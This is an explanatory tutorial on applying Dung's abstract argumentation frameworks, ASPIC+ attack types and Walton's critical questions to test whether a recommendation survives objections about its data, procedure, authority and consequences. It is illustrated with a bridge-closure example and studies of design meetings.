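# Testing whether advice survives counterargument with Dung's abstract argumentation frameworks

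## What the test asks and what it is made of

Abstract argumentation is a method for working out which arguments in a dispute still stand after all objections and replies are considered. It comes from artificial intelligence research. Phan Minh Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995) gave it the form that most later work uses. The method represents a dispute as a diagram in which each argument is a point and an arrow from one point to another means that the first argument attacks the second. Fixed rules then determine a verdict on each argument.

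The method suits a common situation in which someone receives a recommendation, other people object to it, and the adviser replies. The objectors may dispute the data, complain that the adviser skipped a required step, or doubt that the adviser should be advising on the matter at all. After a few rounds, the person who must decide has many claims and no obvious way to tell whether the recommendation has survived. They need to know whether it has a working defence against each objection. Counting the people on each side does not help, because even an excellent reply to one objection leaves the others unanswered.

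### Arguments, attacks and frameworks

An argument is a reason offered for a conclusion. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026), which proposes a language in which AI systems can record scientific work, distinguishes arguments from evidence and claims, though ordinary speech blurs the three. A measured improvement is evidence, and the statement that a new method works better is a claim. The argument connects them, for example by explaining why the comparison between the two methods was fair. A reviewer can accept every number in the results and still break that connection by objecting that the methods ran under different conditions.

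Such an objection is an attack. One argument attacks another when accepting the first is a reason to reject the second. Each attack has one direction, so two arguments that attack each other count as two attacks.

A framework is a set of arguments together with the attacks between them. Dung writes it as a pair:

AF = (AR, attacks), where attacks ⊆ AR × AR

AR is the set of arguments. AR × AR is the set of all ordered pairs of these arguments, and "attacks" is a subset of those pairs. If (A, B) is in that subset, A attacks B. Caminada (2008), in *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics*, represents this as a directed graph, with arguments as nodes and an arrow from each attacker to its target. Caminada writes "defeat" where Dung writes "attack". Newer work uses "defeat" only for an attack that succeeds after accounting for the relative strength of the two arguments, which is the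 more useful convention.

The pair leaves out premises, speakers, dates and degrees of strength. Dung treats an argument as an abstract entity whose role depends only on its relations to other arguments. An earlier paper, *Argument Molecules* (Birnbaum 1982), described networks of propositions with two kinds of link, support and attack. Dung credits that paper with inspiring his opening example but keeps only the attacks, so whatever supports a conclusion has to be part of the argument for it.

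The same calculation can serve many disputes because it ignores the content of the arguments. The paper's 25th-anniversary foreword, also titled *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, illustrates this with debates about vegetarian diets, vaccination and the choice of a drug. In the drug debate, one argument favours the drug that the guidelines prescribe, and another favours a newer drug that did better in a recent trial. Some experts consider the trial's evidence insufficient, and others consider it sufficient. The two drug arguments attack each other, as do the two expert opinions, and the opinion that the evidence is insufficient also attacks the argument for the newer drug. The other two debates have the same pattern of attacks, so any rule that uses only the attacks must give all three the same verdicts.

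### Reinstatement and the last word

Dung opens with a mock argument between two people, I and A, whose countries are at war. They disagree about who is to blame for blocking negotiations. I says his government cannot negotiate with A's because A's government does not recognise it. A answers that I's government does not recognise A's either. Both rely on the common-sense rule that whoever causes a state of affairs is responsible for it, unless the action that caused it was justified. At this stage they are stuck, because each has the same complaint and neither can press it without damaging his own position.

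Then I adds that A's government is a terrorist government. If that stands, I's government had a justification for withholding recognition, the rule no longer makes it responsible, and A's answer fails. Dung labels I's two arguments i₁ and i₂ and A's argument a, which gives this framework:

AR = {i₁, i₂, a}

attacks = {(i₁, a), (a, i₁), (i₂, a)}

Nothing attacks i₂, so it is accepted. It defeats a, the only attacker of i₁, so i₁ is accepted again. Reinstatement is this recovery of an attacked argument when its attackers are defeated. Dung links it to an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", and says the goal of his paper is to give a scientific account of that principle.

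The "last word" here has little to do with timing. The framework doesn't record who spoke when, so i₂ would have the same effect if I had opened with it. i₂ can also be defeated. If A had produced evidence that the charge of terrorism was false, that evidence would attack i₂, and i₁ and a would be deadlocked again.

Caminada gives a simpler case with no stand-off. Ralph goes fishing on Sundays. On Mother's Day, which is a Sunday, he visits his parents instead. In the spring of a leap year, his parents are away on holiday. So on Mother's Day in a leap year, the holiday removes the reason for the visit, and the reason for going fishing holds again. Looking only at the direct attacker of "Ralph goes fishing" would give the wrong answer.

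An objection, like advice, can recover when the answer to it is defeated. Dung describes an exchange in which one person argues for a proposition, a second attacks the argument, the first answers the attack, and the second attacks the answer. If they stop there, the original argument is defeated, although the fourth argument attacks only the answer. Dung calls this an indirect attack. Advice can therefore still fail after the adviser has answered every objection, if someone can defeat one of the answers.

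In Dung's model, a reinstated argument has the same status as one that was never attacked, but people do not seem to treat the two alike. *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (2010) reported two studies in which participants accepted an argument again after its attacker was defeated, but with less confidence than when it had not been attacked. The participants may have read the examples differently from the experimenters, so the finding is hardly decisive against the model. It suggests, though, that an audience may stay uneasy about advice that is fully accepted in the graph.

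### The bridge graph

Suppose an advisory system recommends closing a road bridge to lorries, based on readings from strain gauges, which measure how far the structure stretches under load. Three people object, and each objection gets one reply. R stands for the recommendation. D1, P1 and A1 are the objections about data, procedure and authority, and D2, P2 and A2 are the replies to them.

| Label | Argument | What it attacks |
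|---|---|---|
| R | Close the bridge to lorries, because strain readings exceed the limit. | nothing |
| D1 | Gauge 4 is faulty. | R |
| D2 | Technicians recalibrated gauge 4 yesterday. | D1 |
| P1 | The code requires two inspections and only one took place. | R |
| P2 | An emergency clause waives the second inspection. | P1 |
| A1 | The advising system is not certified for this type of bridge. | R |
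| A2 | The certifying body extended the system's certificate in March. | A1 |

Written as a pair, the framework is:

AR = {R, D1, D2, P1, P2, A1, A2}

attacks = {(D1, R), (P1, R), (A1, R), (D2, D1), (P2, P1), (A2, A1)}

The seven arguments form 49 ordered pairs, and six of those pairs are attacks. The strain readings are not a separate argument because they are the reason given in R.

Reinstatement is enough to decide this case. Nothing attacks D2, P2 or A2, so all three stand, and each defeats the objection it answers. R then has no surviving attacker, so it passes. Larger graphs, especially ones where arguments attack each other in circles, need the formal rules of acceptance.

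Each of the three replies can be present or missing, which makes eight possible versions of the graph, and R passes only in the version with all three. If the emergency clause turns out to cover only floods, for example, P2 drops out. P1 then goes unanswered and R fails, however good the replies about the gauge and the certificate are.

### Why Dung built the model

Dung designed the model to understand how people argue and to find ways of running the same process on a computer, not to check advice. The problem facing his field was that new information can overturn everyday conclusions, whereas a conclusion proved in deductive logic stays proved whatever else one learns. In the standard example, which Prakken gives in *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation*, we presume that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird and birds typically fly, but we withdraw that conclusion on learning that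 Tweety is a penguin. Similarly, in law, an offer and an acceptance ordinarily make a binding contract, but proof that one party was insane can undo it.

Reasoning whose conclusions can later be withdrawn is called nonmonotonic, and by the early 1990s researchers had several competing formal systems for it. Dung showed that some of the main ones were special cases of his theory, including Raymond Reiter's default logic, an argument system by the philosopher John Pollock, and logic programming, in which a program can treat a statement as false when it fails to prove it. Dung argued that these systems share one principle and differ only in how they build their arguments. He found the same pattern outside logic, in the solutions of cooperative games and in the problem of pairing people off so that no two of them would both prefer each other to their partners.

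Prakken says that this unifying work is now largely forgotten and that researchers cite the paper almost exclusively for its general theory of frameworks. One later use of that theory is testing recommendations. *Deliberation dialogues for reasoning about safety critical actions* describes ProCLAIM, an argument-based model in which a mediator program tells participants which moves they may make, decides which of their arguments are relevant enough to admit, and evaluates the admitted arguments to assess whether a proposed action should go ahead. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) uses Dung's pair to sort conflicting evidence before a language model answers.

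### What a pass means

A recommendation passes when every argument in the framework that attacks it is itself attacked by an argument that stands. For the bridge, this means that D2, P2 and A2 together defend R against D1, P1 and A1. Dung writes that a rational agent defends an argument "from within his world", meaning that the agent can use only the arguments he has.

A recommendation can pass the test and still be false. D2 stands only because nothing on the graph attacks it, and nobody had to check the maintenance log. If the technicians never recalibrated gauge 4, R still passes until somebody adds that fact as an argument. The arrows can also be wrong. If the strain readings date from last week, yesterday's recalibration does not make them reliable, and the arrow from D2 to D1 should not be there. The calculation cannot detect this mistake because it treats D2 as a point with no content.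 Even a recommendation with an absurd reason behind it passes if nobody objects.

Dung split an argumentation system into a unit that generates the arguments and attacks and a unit that determines which arguments are acceptable. The rules of acceptance belong to the second unit and don't correct errors made in the first. Some later designs add a check between the two. LARA, the scheme in *Beyond Natural Language*, first checks that each argument contains the support its rule of inference requires, and it marks a claim with no complete argument behind it as a "gap" rather than as defeated. Dung's framework has no such category, so the people who draw the graph must do that checking themselves.

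Advice can also pass the test when there is a better objection that nobody has raised. For example, an engineer who has not yet spoken may know of a fault in the strain limit itself. Such objections need separate treatment.

The decision-maker may remain unconvinced even after a sound pass. The anniversary foreword distinguishes accepting something from believing it, as when someone accepts a supreme court's decision but disbelieves it. Similarly, the bridge's owner can accept R as the recommendation that survived the dispute and close the bridge to lorries, while doubting that the bridge was ever in danger.

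A fail needs to be interpreted as carefully as a pass. If P1 stands because the emergency clause does not apply, the recommendation rests on one fewer inspection than required, but the strain readings may still be correct. No argument on the graph has the conclusion that lorries can safely cross, so the defeat of R does not support keeping the bridge open to them.

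## Stating objections to the data, the procedure and the authority

The arrow from D1 to R in the bridge graph doesn't show which part of R the objection attacks. "Gauge 4 is faulty" could deny one of R's premises, block a step in its reasoning, or count directly against closing the bridge. Whoever draws the graph has to identify the part first, because an objection that attacks no part of R should not get an arrow. This requires breaking R into its premises, reasoning steps and conclusion.

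### Inside an argument

ASPIC+ is a formal framework for building structured arguments, to which one can apply Dung's rules. Prakken (2018), in *Argument*, describes an ASPIC+ argument as a tree. The argument starts from premises, each inference derives a new statement from earlier ones, and the last statement is the conclusion. The reasoning that leads to any statement along the way is itself an argument, called a subargument of the whole.

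Premises are either axioms, which are certain and cannot be attacked, or ordinary premises, which can. Inference rules are either strict or defeasible. A strict rule, written →, guarantees its conclusion if its premises are true. A defeasible rule, written ⇒, supports its conclusion unless there is a good reason to reject it.

Suppose that the readings above the limit came from gauge 4. R then opens up like this:

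1. Gauge 4 recorded the strain accurately. (ordinary premise)
2. The advising system reports that the recorded strain is above the limit for this bridge. (ordinary premise)
3. The strain is above the limit. (from lines 1 and 2, by a defeasible rule)
4. The owner should close the bridge to lorries. (from line 3, by a defeasible rule)

The short version of R, "close the bridge to lorries, because strain readings exceed the limit", left out line 2. The owner is relying on the system's comparison of the record with the limit, and A1 can attack that reliance.

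### Undermining, undercutting and rebutting

Two of the three kinds of attack in ASPIC+ come from John Pollock, who explains them in *Defeasible Reasoning* with an example about swans. After seeing many white swans, someone concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells them that not all swans are white. His statement is a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to deny the conclusion.

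Next Simon, who is very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. This removes the support that Herbert's word provided for the statement. Simon doesn't dispute that Herbert made the statement, and he gives no reason to think it false, since an incompetent person can be right by accident. Pollock calls this kind of objection an undercutting defeater.

ASPIC+ adds undermining, which is an attack on a premise. The definitions in Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, come to the following, where −φ is the negation of a statement φ and n(r) is the statement that rule r applies:

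- A undermines B if the conclusion of A is −φ and φ is an ordinary premise of B.
- A undercuts B if the conclusion of A is −n(r) and r is a defeasible rule that B uses.
- A rebuts B if the conclusion of A is −φ and B reaches φ, at the end or along the way, by a defeasible rule.

An objector cannot attack a strict step, because it allows no exceptions. For example, someone who wears a ring is presumably married, and a married person is by definition not a bachelor. An objector who thinks this person is a bachelor therefore has to attack the claim that the person is married.

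An attack on a subargument also counts as an attack on every argument that contains it, so the bridge graph can show three arrows into R even though the objections attack different lines.

The kind of attack affects how many arrows to draw. If Jones reports that it is raining and Smith reports that it is not, each report is a reason to reject the other, so there is an arrow in each direction. Undercutting needs only one arrow, because Herbert's statement about swans is no evidence of his competence. In Prakken's account, undercutting attacks succeed regardless of which argument is stronger, while the other two kinds can fail against a stronger target.

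Prakken gives an example that contains all three kinds of attack. Peter, a professor of economics, says that lowering taxes increases productivity. Because he is an expert, this is presumably true, and because higher productivity is good, taxes should be lowered. One objector rebuts the recommendation by arguing that lower taxes also increase inequality, which is bad, so taxes should not be lowered. Another undercuts the step from Peter's word to the claim about productivity by saying that Peter has political ambitions and that people with such ambitions are usually unreliable about taxes. A defender of Peter undermines a premise of this second objection by answering that he is never on television and that people who are never on television usually have no political ambitions.

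Some writers would do without undercutting by making every step in an argument deductive, so that an objector can only attack the premises. *Rigorous Deductive Argumentation for Socially Relevant Issues* (Wehr, 2015) defends this approach and claims that any really solid defeasible argument can, with enough effort, become a solid deductive one. Critics can then find the weak points more easily, because these have to appear as explicit premises.

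Prakken's main worry is how this handles rules with exceptions. "Men usually have no beard" is a fair generalisation, but rewriting it as the deductive premise "if someone is a man, he has no beard" implies that anyone with a beard is not a man, which doesn't follow from a defeasible rule. Defeasible rules are also easier to use for testing advice, because the adviser doesn't have to list every exception in advance and objectors can add exceptions as they find them.

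### Toulmin's version

Many readers will know a different way of dividing up an argument, which the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958. Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse*, describe its six parts with Toulmin's example about Harry:

| Part | Example | Nearest equivalent in ASPIC+ |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Harry is a British subject. | conclusion |
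| Data | Harry was born in Bermuda. | premise |
| Warrant | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. | defeasible rule, or a premise that states one |
| Backing | certain statutes and legal provisions | an argument for the warrant |
| Qualifier | presumably | the use of a defeasible rule instead of a strict one |
| Rebuttal | unless both his parents were aliens | undercutting attack |

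The last row is easy to misread because Toulmin and ASPIC+ use the word "rebut" differently. If both of Harry's parents were aliens, his birth in Bermuda no longer supports the claim that he is a British subject, but he may have become one in some other way. So what Toulmin calls a rebuttal is an undercutting attack in ASPIC+. A rebutting attack would need a reason to think that Harry is not a British subject.

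The word "data" can also mislead, because Toulmin uses it for any fact that an argument starts from, including the fact that an expert said something. In R, both the gauge record and the system's report are data, although people would normally treat objections to the report as objections to the authority.

Checking a warrant's backing helps to find objections that are easy to miss. The step from line 3 to line 4 relies on the warrant that owners should close a bridge to lorries when its strain is above the limit. The backing for that warrant might be the bridge code. An objector can accept every reading and still argue that the code has since changed.

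### Data, procedure and authority as a checklist

Data, procedure and authority are headings in a practical checklist for finding objections. They are not part of Dung's theory, which ignores what arguments are about, and they do not correspond one to one with the three kinds of attack. In the bridge graph, they work out as follows:

| Attack | Kind | What it hits |
|---|---|---|
| D1 on R | undermining | line 1, that gauge 4 recorded the strain accurately |
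| P1 on R | undercutting | the step from line 3 to line 4 |
| A1 on R | undercutting | the step from the system's report to line 3 |
| D2 on D1 | undermining | the premise that gauge 4 is faulty |
| P2 on P1 | undercutting | the step from the missing inspection to "the owner may not close the bridge yet" |
| A2 on A1 | undermining | the premise that the system has no certificate for this type of bridge |

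The bridge graph has no arrow from R back to D1, even though "gauge 4 is accurate" and "gauge 4 is faulty" contradict each other. In a full ASPIC+ model, line 1 would be a small argument of its own and could attack D1. The bridge graph leaves this attack out because R merely assumes that the gauge works, and an unsupported assumption is a poor reason to reject a report of a fault. D2 supplies the missing evidence for line 1.

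**Data.** Most objections to data deny a premise, but an objector can also accept every figure and deny that the figures show what the adviser thinks. Suppose line 1 had said only that gauge 4 displayed a value above the limit. D1 would then undercut the step from the display to the actual strain, and would leave the premise alone because everyone can see the display. *On a Razor's Edge* (Walton, 2014) retells a similar example from Pollock, in which an object looks red under a red light. The light makes the object's appearance poor evidence that it is red, but gives no reason to think it is some other colour. The arrow from D1 to R is the same with either wording of line 1, so the choice matters mostly when someone compares the strengths of the two arguments.

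Data that reach the owner through a person usually involve several steps, each with its own weak point. Prakken (2025) analyzes the testimony of Bob, who says he remembers seeing John in Holland Park, where a robbery took place. We infer from Bob's statement that he does remember this, from his memory that he saw John there, and from his seeing John that John was there. Bob has since seen a newspaper picture of John alongside a report of the robbery, which may have distorted his memory. That undercuts the second inference without calling Bob's honesty into question. A bridge inspector who reports a crack from memory is open to the same objection.

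**Procedure.** Which step an objection about a skipped procedure attacks depends on what the procedure is for. P1 is the objection that the code requires two inspections and only one took place. If the second inspection exists to catch the first inspector's mistakes, the owner has less reason without it to believe that the strain is above the limit, so P1 attacks the step to line 3. If the second inspection is a legal condition for closing a road, P1 attacks the step to line 4 and line 3 is unaffected.

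We can tell these apart by supposing that everyone already knew the strain was above the limit. A complaint about a flawed method would then no longer matter, but a complaint about the right to act still would. P1 appeals to the code, so it counts as a complaint about the right to act in the bridge graph.

P2 depends on this reading. An emergency clause can waive a legal condition, but it can't supply the evidence that a second inspection would have produced. The objection that one inspection is too unreliable is a separate argument, which P2 does not attack.

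**Authority.** These objections usually undercut an inference from someone's say-so. They need the most care, partly because "authority" can mean either knowledge or power.

The checklist also misses objections about consequences. An objector might say, "Keep the bridge open to lorries, because the only diversion runs past a school." This rebuts R but doesn't concern the data, the procedure or the authority. Prakken (2018) discusses a standard pattern for such cases, the argument from good consequences: an action leads to a result, the result is good, so other things being equal one should take the action. Three questions test it. Would closing the bridge to lorries reduce the strain? Would it also cause something bad? Could the owner reduce the strain another way, such as with a weight limit? In Prakken's analysis, a "no" to the first undermines a premise, a "yes" to the second leads to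 a rebuttal, and a "yes" to the third undercuts the argument. It makes sense to add "consequences" as a fourth heading for any recommendation to act.

### When the argument rests on an expert's word

The philosopher Douglas Walton studied many common patterns of argument, each with a list of critical questions that someone can ask about it. In the version that Prakken uses, the argument from expert opinion runs:

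E has expertise in some domain D. According to E, a statement P holds, and P belongs to that domain. So P presumably holds.

The step from line 2 to line 3 of R has this form, with the advising system as E and "the strain is above the limit" as P. The table lists Walton's six questions, each with an invented objection it could lead to and the kind of attack Prakken assigns to it.

| Critical question | Possible objection to R | Kind of attack |
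|---|---|---|
| Is E credible as an expert source? | The system misjudged the strain on three earlier bridges. | undercutting |
| Is E an expert in domain D? | Its developers tested it only on steel bridges, and this one is concrete. | undermining |
| What did E assert that implies P? | Its report says that the strain is close to the limit. | undermining |
| Is E personally reliable as a source? | Its operator earns a fee for every closure. | undercutting |
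| Is P consistent with what other experts assert? | The county's engineer puts the strain below the limit. | rebutting |
| Is E's assertion based on evidence? | The system issued its report before the gauge data arrived. | undercutting |

A1 could be an answer to the question about domain. It undercuts the step in R because R does not include the premise that the system is an expert on this type of bridge. If R included that premise, A1 would undermine R instead.

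A question has no conclusion, so it is not yet an argument. According to Prakken, critical questions show which counterarguments are possible and point to investigations that could uncover them. Someone who asks whether the operator has a financial interest has therefore found something to investigate, but can add an attack arrow only after finding such an interest, for example a fee.

For some questions, though, it seems wrong to expect the objector to supply the evidence. If nobody has ever shown that the system understands concrete bridges, the adviser should have to show it. The Carneades Argumentation System, one of the programs that Walton discusses, handles this by sorting critical questions into assumptions and exceptions. An assumption holds until someone questions it, and then the adviser must support it. An exception defeats the argument only if the objector has evidence for it.

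The graph can represent both assumptions and exceptions. For an assumption, the unanswered question becomes an argument such as "R relies on the system's expertise in concrete bridges, and nobody has shown that it has any". That argument attacks R until the adviser adds a reply that defeats it. For an exception, the objector has to state the evidence as the premise of an attack. Without this second category, anyone could defeat any expert by asking whether they are honest. Courts face a similar problem when deciding whether to admit expert testimony. In *Argument from Expert Opinion as Legal Evidence*, Godden and Walton (2006) argue that the criteria American courts use are best understood as critical questions.

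Walton reports Mizrahi's argument that expert opinion gives weak support or none, even when the premises are true, which cites evidence that experts are only slightly more accurate than chance. Walton objects that Mizrahi reduces the pattern to "E says that A, therefore A" and ignores the other premises. This is a fair reply to the claim that such arguments are always fallacious, but it does not answer the evidence about accuracy. If experts in some field do little better than chance, that fact undercuts every argument from expert opinion in the field, and an objector should add it to the graph.

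Walton advises questioning experts instead of deciding whether to trust them. This is hard because people tend to defer to experts, and a layperson who raises doubts can look presumptuous. A written list of questions helps because it makes asking them part of the routine.

### Correct advice without a mandate

Advice can be correct even if the person giving it has no authority to do so. Suppose an engineer from the neighbouring county examines the bridge, finds the strain well above the limit and orders the owner to close it to lorries. The owner's lawyer correctly objects that the engineer has no authority over bridges in this county, but the strain is still above the limit.

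Walton insists on distinguishing expertise from authority, which is the wider notion. The engineer's visit produced two arguments. The first is that the owner should close the bridge because the strain is above the limit. The second is that the owner must close it because an official ordered the closure. The lawyer's objection defeats only the second. If the graph represents both arguments as one point, the objection also appears to defeat the finding about strain, and lorries may keep crossing a bridge that cannot safely carry them.

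The missing mandate can still matter to the first argument if it affects what the owner can do. If only the county can legally close the road, an order from the owner may have no effect. The conclusion should then change to "ask the county to close the bridge to lorries", which the same finding supports.

A1 has this ambiguity too. A certificate may be evidence that a system is competent, or a licence required for official use of the system's advice. The bridge graph treats it as evidence. An objector who means a licence should say so, because the objection then attacks the step to line 4.

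### Attacking an adviser nobody needs to trust

Objectors also attack advisers whose arguments don't depend on trusting the adviser. Wehr gives the example of a forensics expert who testifies from skid marks that a car was travelling at least 75 miles per hour. At first the prosecution's argument is that the expert said so. But the prosecutor is prepared to replace it with a longer argument based on the length of the skid marks, the weight of the car, the friction of the tyres and other measurements that people can check against photographs and evidence from the scene.

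Once the prosecutor makes that replacement, "the expert is biased" no longer undercuts the argument. The bias may be a good reason to check the figures more carefully, but an opponent now has to identify a wrong measurement or a mistake in the physics. Similarly, if the advising system published the gauge record, the limit and its calculation, and the owner could check them, R would no longer include line 2. This would remove the arrow from A1, so R would no longer need A2.

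An objector can still question the report of the person who took the measurements. The owner must also be able to follow the calculation. An owner who hires a consultant to check it is trusting the consultant instead of the system, so Walton's questions now apply to the consultant.

### Authority in aircraft design meetings

*Negotiation in collaborative assessment of design solutions*, a field study of engineers by Martin, Détienne and Lavigne, gives some idea of when people turn to authority. The researchers observed seven meetings at a French aircraft company, where specialists judged proposals for the centre section of a new aircraft. They recorded and transcribed the discussions, then asked the participants to check the researchers' classification of the arguments.

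They counted an argument as an argument from authority when speakers presented it as beyond dispute. Its authority could come from the standing of the speaker's discipline within the company, a recognised expert ("It's Alphonse who said it"), or knowledge everyone in the room shared, such as how a similar part had worked before.

Détienne, Martin and Lavigne give a fuller account in *Viewpoints in co-design*. They divided six meetings into ten discussions of particular design problems, and in 90% of these the arguments followed the same order. The specialists first checked a proposal against requirements such as weight and strength. If they still disagreed, they compared it with alternatives or earlier designs. They appealed to authority only if that failed too.

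Eight of the ten discussions ended in agreement. Appeals to an expert or to a discipline's standing settled two, and shared knowledge of earlier solutions helped to settle five. Both discussions that authority settled were between the designers of the aircraft's structure and the designers who install its systems. Under the company's older process, the structure designers worked first and their solutions set the specifications for the others, and they still had higher status.

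This is one project at one company, and Détienne and colleagues call for further studies to see whether the results generalise. But if people tend to appeal to authority after they run out of technical arguments, those appeals probably cover the points on which the technical arguments were weakest. The record of a meeting should therefore show which claims rest on authority. "Alphonse said so" is an argument from expert opinion, so all six questions apply. "The structure team has decided" may rest only on rank, which is no evidence about strength or weight.

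Shared experience is usually easier to test because somebody can look up what happened, though that may be slow. When the specialists in one discussion disagreed about an earlier design, recovering the facts took three months.

### Writing R and its objections

Prakken and de Winter, in *Abstraction in Argumentation*, use an example from earlier research to show how drawing the graph straight from what people said can go wrong. Tom proposes a hike because there is time for one. Ben says they should cancel because it is cloudy and clouds are a sign of rain. Tom answers that the clouds are only early mist and the day will be sunny. Dan says that the clouds are not mist, but that they won't grow, so it will stay dry and they can go.

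The earlier researchers drew this as a chain in which each remark attacks the one before. Dan's remark then defeats Tom's answer to Ben, so Dan seems to oppose the hike, although he favours it. The researchers concluded that Dung's frameworks were missing something. Prakken and de Winter wrote out the premises and steps of each argument and got a graph without this problem. Dan had made two claims. His claim that the clouds are not mist attacks Tom's answer, and his claim that it will stay dry conflicts with Ben's forecast of rain. The chain had left out the second conflict.

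The following procedure keeps each point on the graph to one claim:

1. Write R as a single action and say who should take it. "Close the bridge to lorries and replace the gauges" is two recommendations and needs two points.
2. List the premises and steps behind R, including the ones that seem too obvious to state. In one of the aircraft meetings, a structure designer rejected a proposal by saying that something similar had fractured on another aircraft. Only when the others failed to react did he explain that one beam had shifted by about 2 millimetres relative to another.
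3. Give independent reasons separate points. If gauge 2 also shows too much strain, that is a second argument for closing the bridge, and D1 does not attack it. As Pollock notes, a conclusion survives if at least one argument for it does.
4. Mark each line that depends on someone's word, and name the person or system.
5. Go through data, procedure, authority and consequences. Write each objection in the form "because of this, that line is false" or "because of this, that step fails". If nobody can complete the sentence, leave the arrow out for now.
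6. Split any objection that completes the sentence in two ways. "Only one inspection took place" may need one point for the weaker evidence and another for the breach of the code.
7. Check that both sides mean the same thing by the same word. In the aircraft study, "cost" meant the cost of production to one discipline and the cost of design to another. At the bridge, "limit" could mean the strain at which the code requires action or the strain at which the steel starts to deform.
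8. Write the replies in the same way, and check each one against the exact wording of the objection. "The system has an excellent record" does not answer A1, which says that the system is not certified for this type of bridge. "The certifying body extended the system's certificate in March" does, provided that the certificate covers this type.

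## Deciding which attacks succeed

Suppose the county's lawyer reads P2, the reply that an emergency clause waives the second inspection, and answers that the emergency clause covers only immediate danger. This new argument is P3. It has nothing to do with the strain readings, yet the verdict on R now depends on the arrows between P3 and P2:

| Arrows between P2 and P3 | Verdict on R |
|---|---|
| none, because P3 is not on the graph | accepted |
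| P2 and P3 attack each other | undecided |
| only P3 attacks P2 | rejected |

The rules in the next section produce these verdicts. For each pair of arguments, someone has to decide whether they conflict, which one attacks the other, and whether the attack succeeds given their strengths. Two people who agree on the wording of every argument can still disagree about the bridge because one drew an arrow that the other left out.

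### Whether to draw an arrow

P3 attacks P2 only with the added premise that the bridge is in no immediate danger, which the lawyer did not state. If the bridge could give way today, the clause would apply even on the lawyer's narrow reading. From here on, P3 includes the added premise.

People often leave out premises like this. In an example from Modgil's *Revisiting Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Paul argues that a newspaper should not publish information about an affair of Tony Blair's, because Blair is no longer a public figure, the information is private and publishing it is not in the public interest. Trevor answers, "but Blair is UN envoy for the Middle East". Trevor clearly means this as an attack, but it could be aimed at any of Paul's three premises, at his conclusion, or at the step between them.

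Modgil's remedy is for Paul to ask Trevor why his argument counts against Paul's. Trevor then explains that the appointment puts the affair in the public interest, and Paul can reply that the job has no bearing on sexual morality. That reply would have missed the point if Trevor had instead meant that an envoy is a public figure.

Two statements can support opposite conclusions without contradicting each other. *Towards a Benchmark of Natural Language Arguments* (2014) counts the claim that chewing coca is bad for human health as an attack on the claim that it can offer an energy boost, although both can be true. Under the ASPIC+ definitions, there is no attack until someone completes the arguments. If one concludes that people should chew coca and the other that they should not, they conflict. If both only describe coca's effects, the graph should not include an attack between them.

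An arrow should also start from the argument whose final conclusion causes the conflict. Modgil and Prakken (2018) illustrate this in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*. "Tweety is a penguin, so Tweety does not fly" attacks "Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies". A longer argument could build on the first by adding that animals that don't fly have no wings, so Tweety has no wings. This longer argument does not attack the claim that Tweety flies, because its conclusion is about wings. If it did, every further inference from "Tweety does not fly" would add another arrow for the same disagreement.

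### Which way the arrow points

P3 could rebut P2 or undercut it. If the lawyer concludes that the clause does not waive the second inspection, P3 contradicts P2's conclusion, and the two attack each other. If the lawyer concludes only that strain above the limit is not enough to make the clause apply, P3 undercuts a step in P2, and P2 does not attack P3.

A small difference in an unstated rule can also change the direction of an attack. In an example that Modgil discusses, one argument is that Joe has no arms, so he cannot use a hammer, so he did not strike a nail into Jack's antique coffee table. On the other side, Joe dislikes Jack and there is a nail in the table. These facts count against Joe only when combined with a rule that links them to his guilt. If the rule is defeasible, the two arguments attack each other, and the one about Joe's arms can defend itself. If the rule is strict,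 its conclusion is immune to attack, so the only arrow points at the argument about Joe's arms, which is defeated. A strict rule is obviously wrong here, but a graph that shows only the arrow does not show that someone has assumed one.

A contradiction in classical logic has no direction, so Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Directionality of Attacks in Natural Language Argumentation*, tested whether people see any attacks as one-way. They ran one study with undergraduates and another with experts in argumentation theory. Both groups saw pairs of short arguments, such as a claim from an encyclopedia and an objection that the encyclopedia is unreliable. Participants systematically read some conflicts as one-way, and their judgements fitted ASPIC+ better than a rival framework in which an attack on a premise can run one way even when neither argument is stronger.

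This finding affects the reinstatement experiments, in which people regained only part of their confidence in an argument after its attacker was defeated. The experimenters intended one-way attacks, but the attacks were on premises. In one example, the first argument says that Alex's car will halt because its battery is not working, and the second says that the battery is working because it was changed today, so each contradicts the other. Prakken and de Winter show that if all such attacks are drawn in both directions, there is at least one reading of the graph under which the first argument is no longer accepted, so the participants may have been right to be less confident.

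### Attack and defeat

Two arguments can attack each other even when one is far better than the other. This is why later researchers separated attack from defeat, which is an attack that succeeds. Amgoud and Cayrol (2013), in *On the Acceptability of Arguments in Preference-based Argumentation*, a paper that first appeared in 1998, add a preference relation to Dung's pair of arguments and attacks. With ≻ for "is strictly preferred to", the rule is:

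A defeats B if and only if A attacks B and not (B ≻ A)

One then applies Dung's rules to the defeats and ignores the failed attacks. Amgoud and Cayrol reverse the two terms, using "defeat" for any attack and "attack" for one that succeeds.

Under this rule, an attack fails only when there is a reason to prefer its target. It succeeds if the two arguments are equally strong or if nobody can compare them.

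An argument can survive because nothing attacks it, because it is stronger than its attackers, or because other arguments defend it. An earlier version of Amgoud and Cayrol's theory allows only the first two. That version discards A if a stronger argument B attacks A, even if a still stronger argument C defeats B. The later version accepts A because C defends it.

Preferences can come from many sources, and Cramer and Guillaume used two common ones in their examples, specificity and recency. In one example, a person says that Mary's pet Maxy cannot escape from a large cage, and another points out that Maxy is a tiny snake and can fit through the holes. The second argument wins because it is more specific. In another, an encyclopedia from 2003 calls a substance an enzyme, but a research article from 2006 establishes that it is not one, and the article wins because it is more recent.

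Suppose the two readings of the clause contradict each other, so P2 and P3 attack each other. If the lawyer is quoting the code's definition of an emergency and the adviser is relying on memory, P3 is stronger. P2's attack then fails, P3 defeats P2, and R is rejected. If the lawyer is the one relying on memory, P3's attack fails, P2 defeats P3, and R is accepted as though nobody had raised P3.

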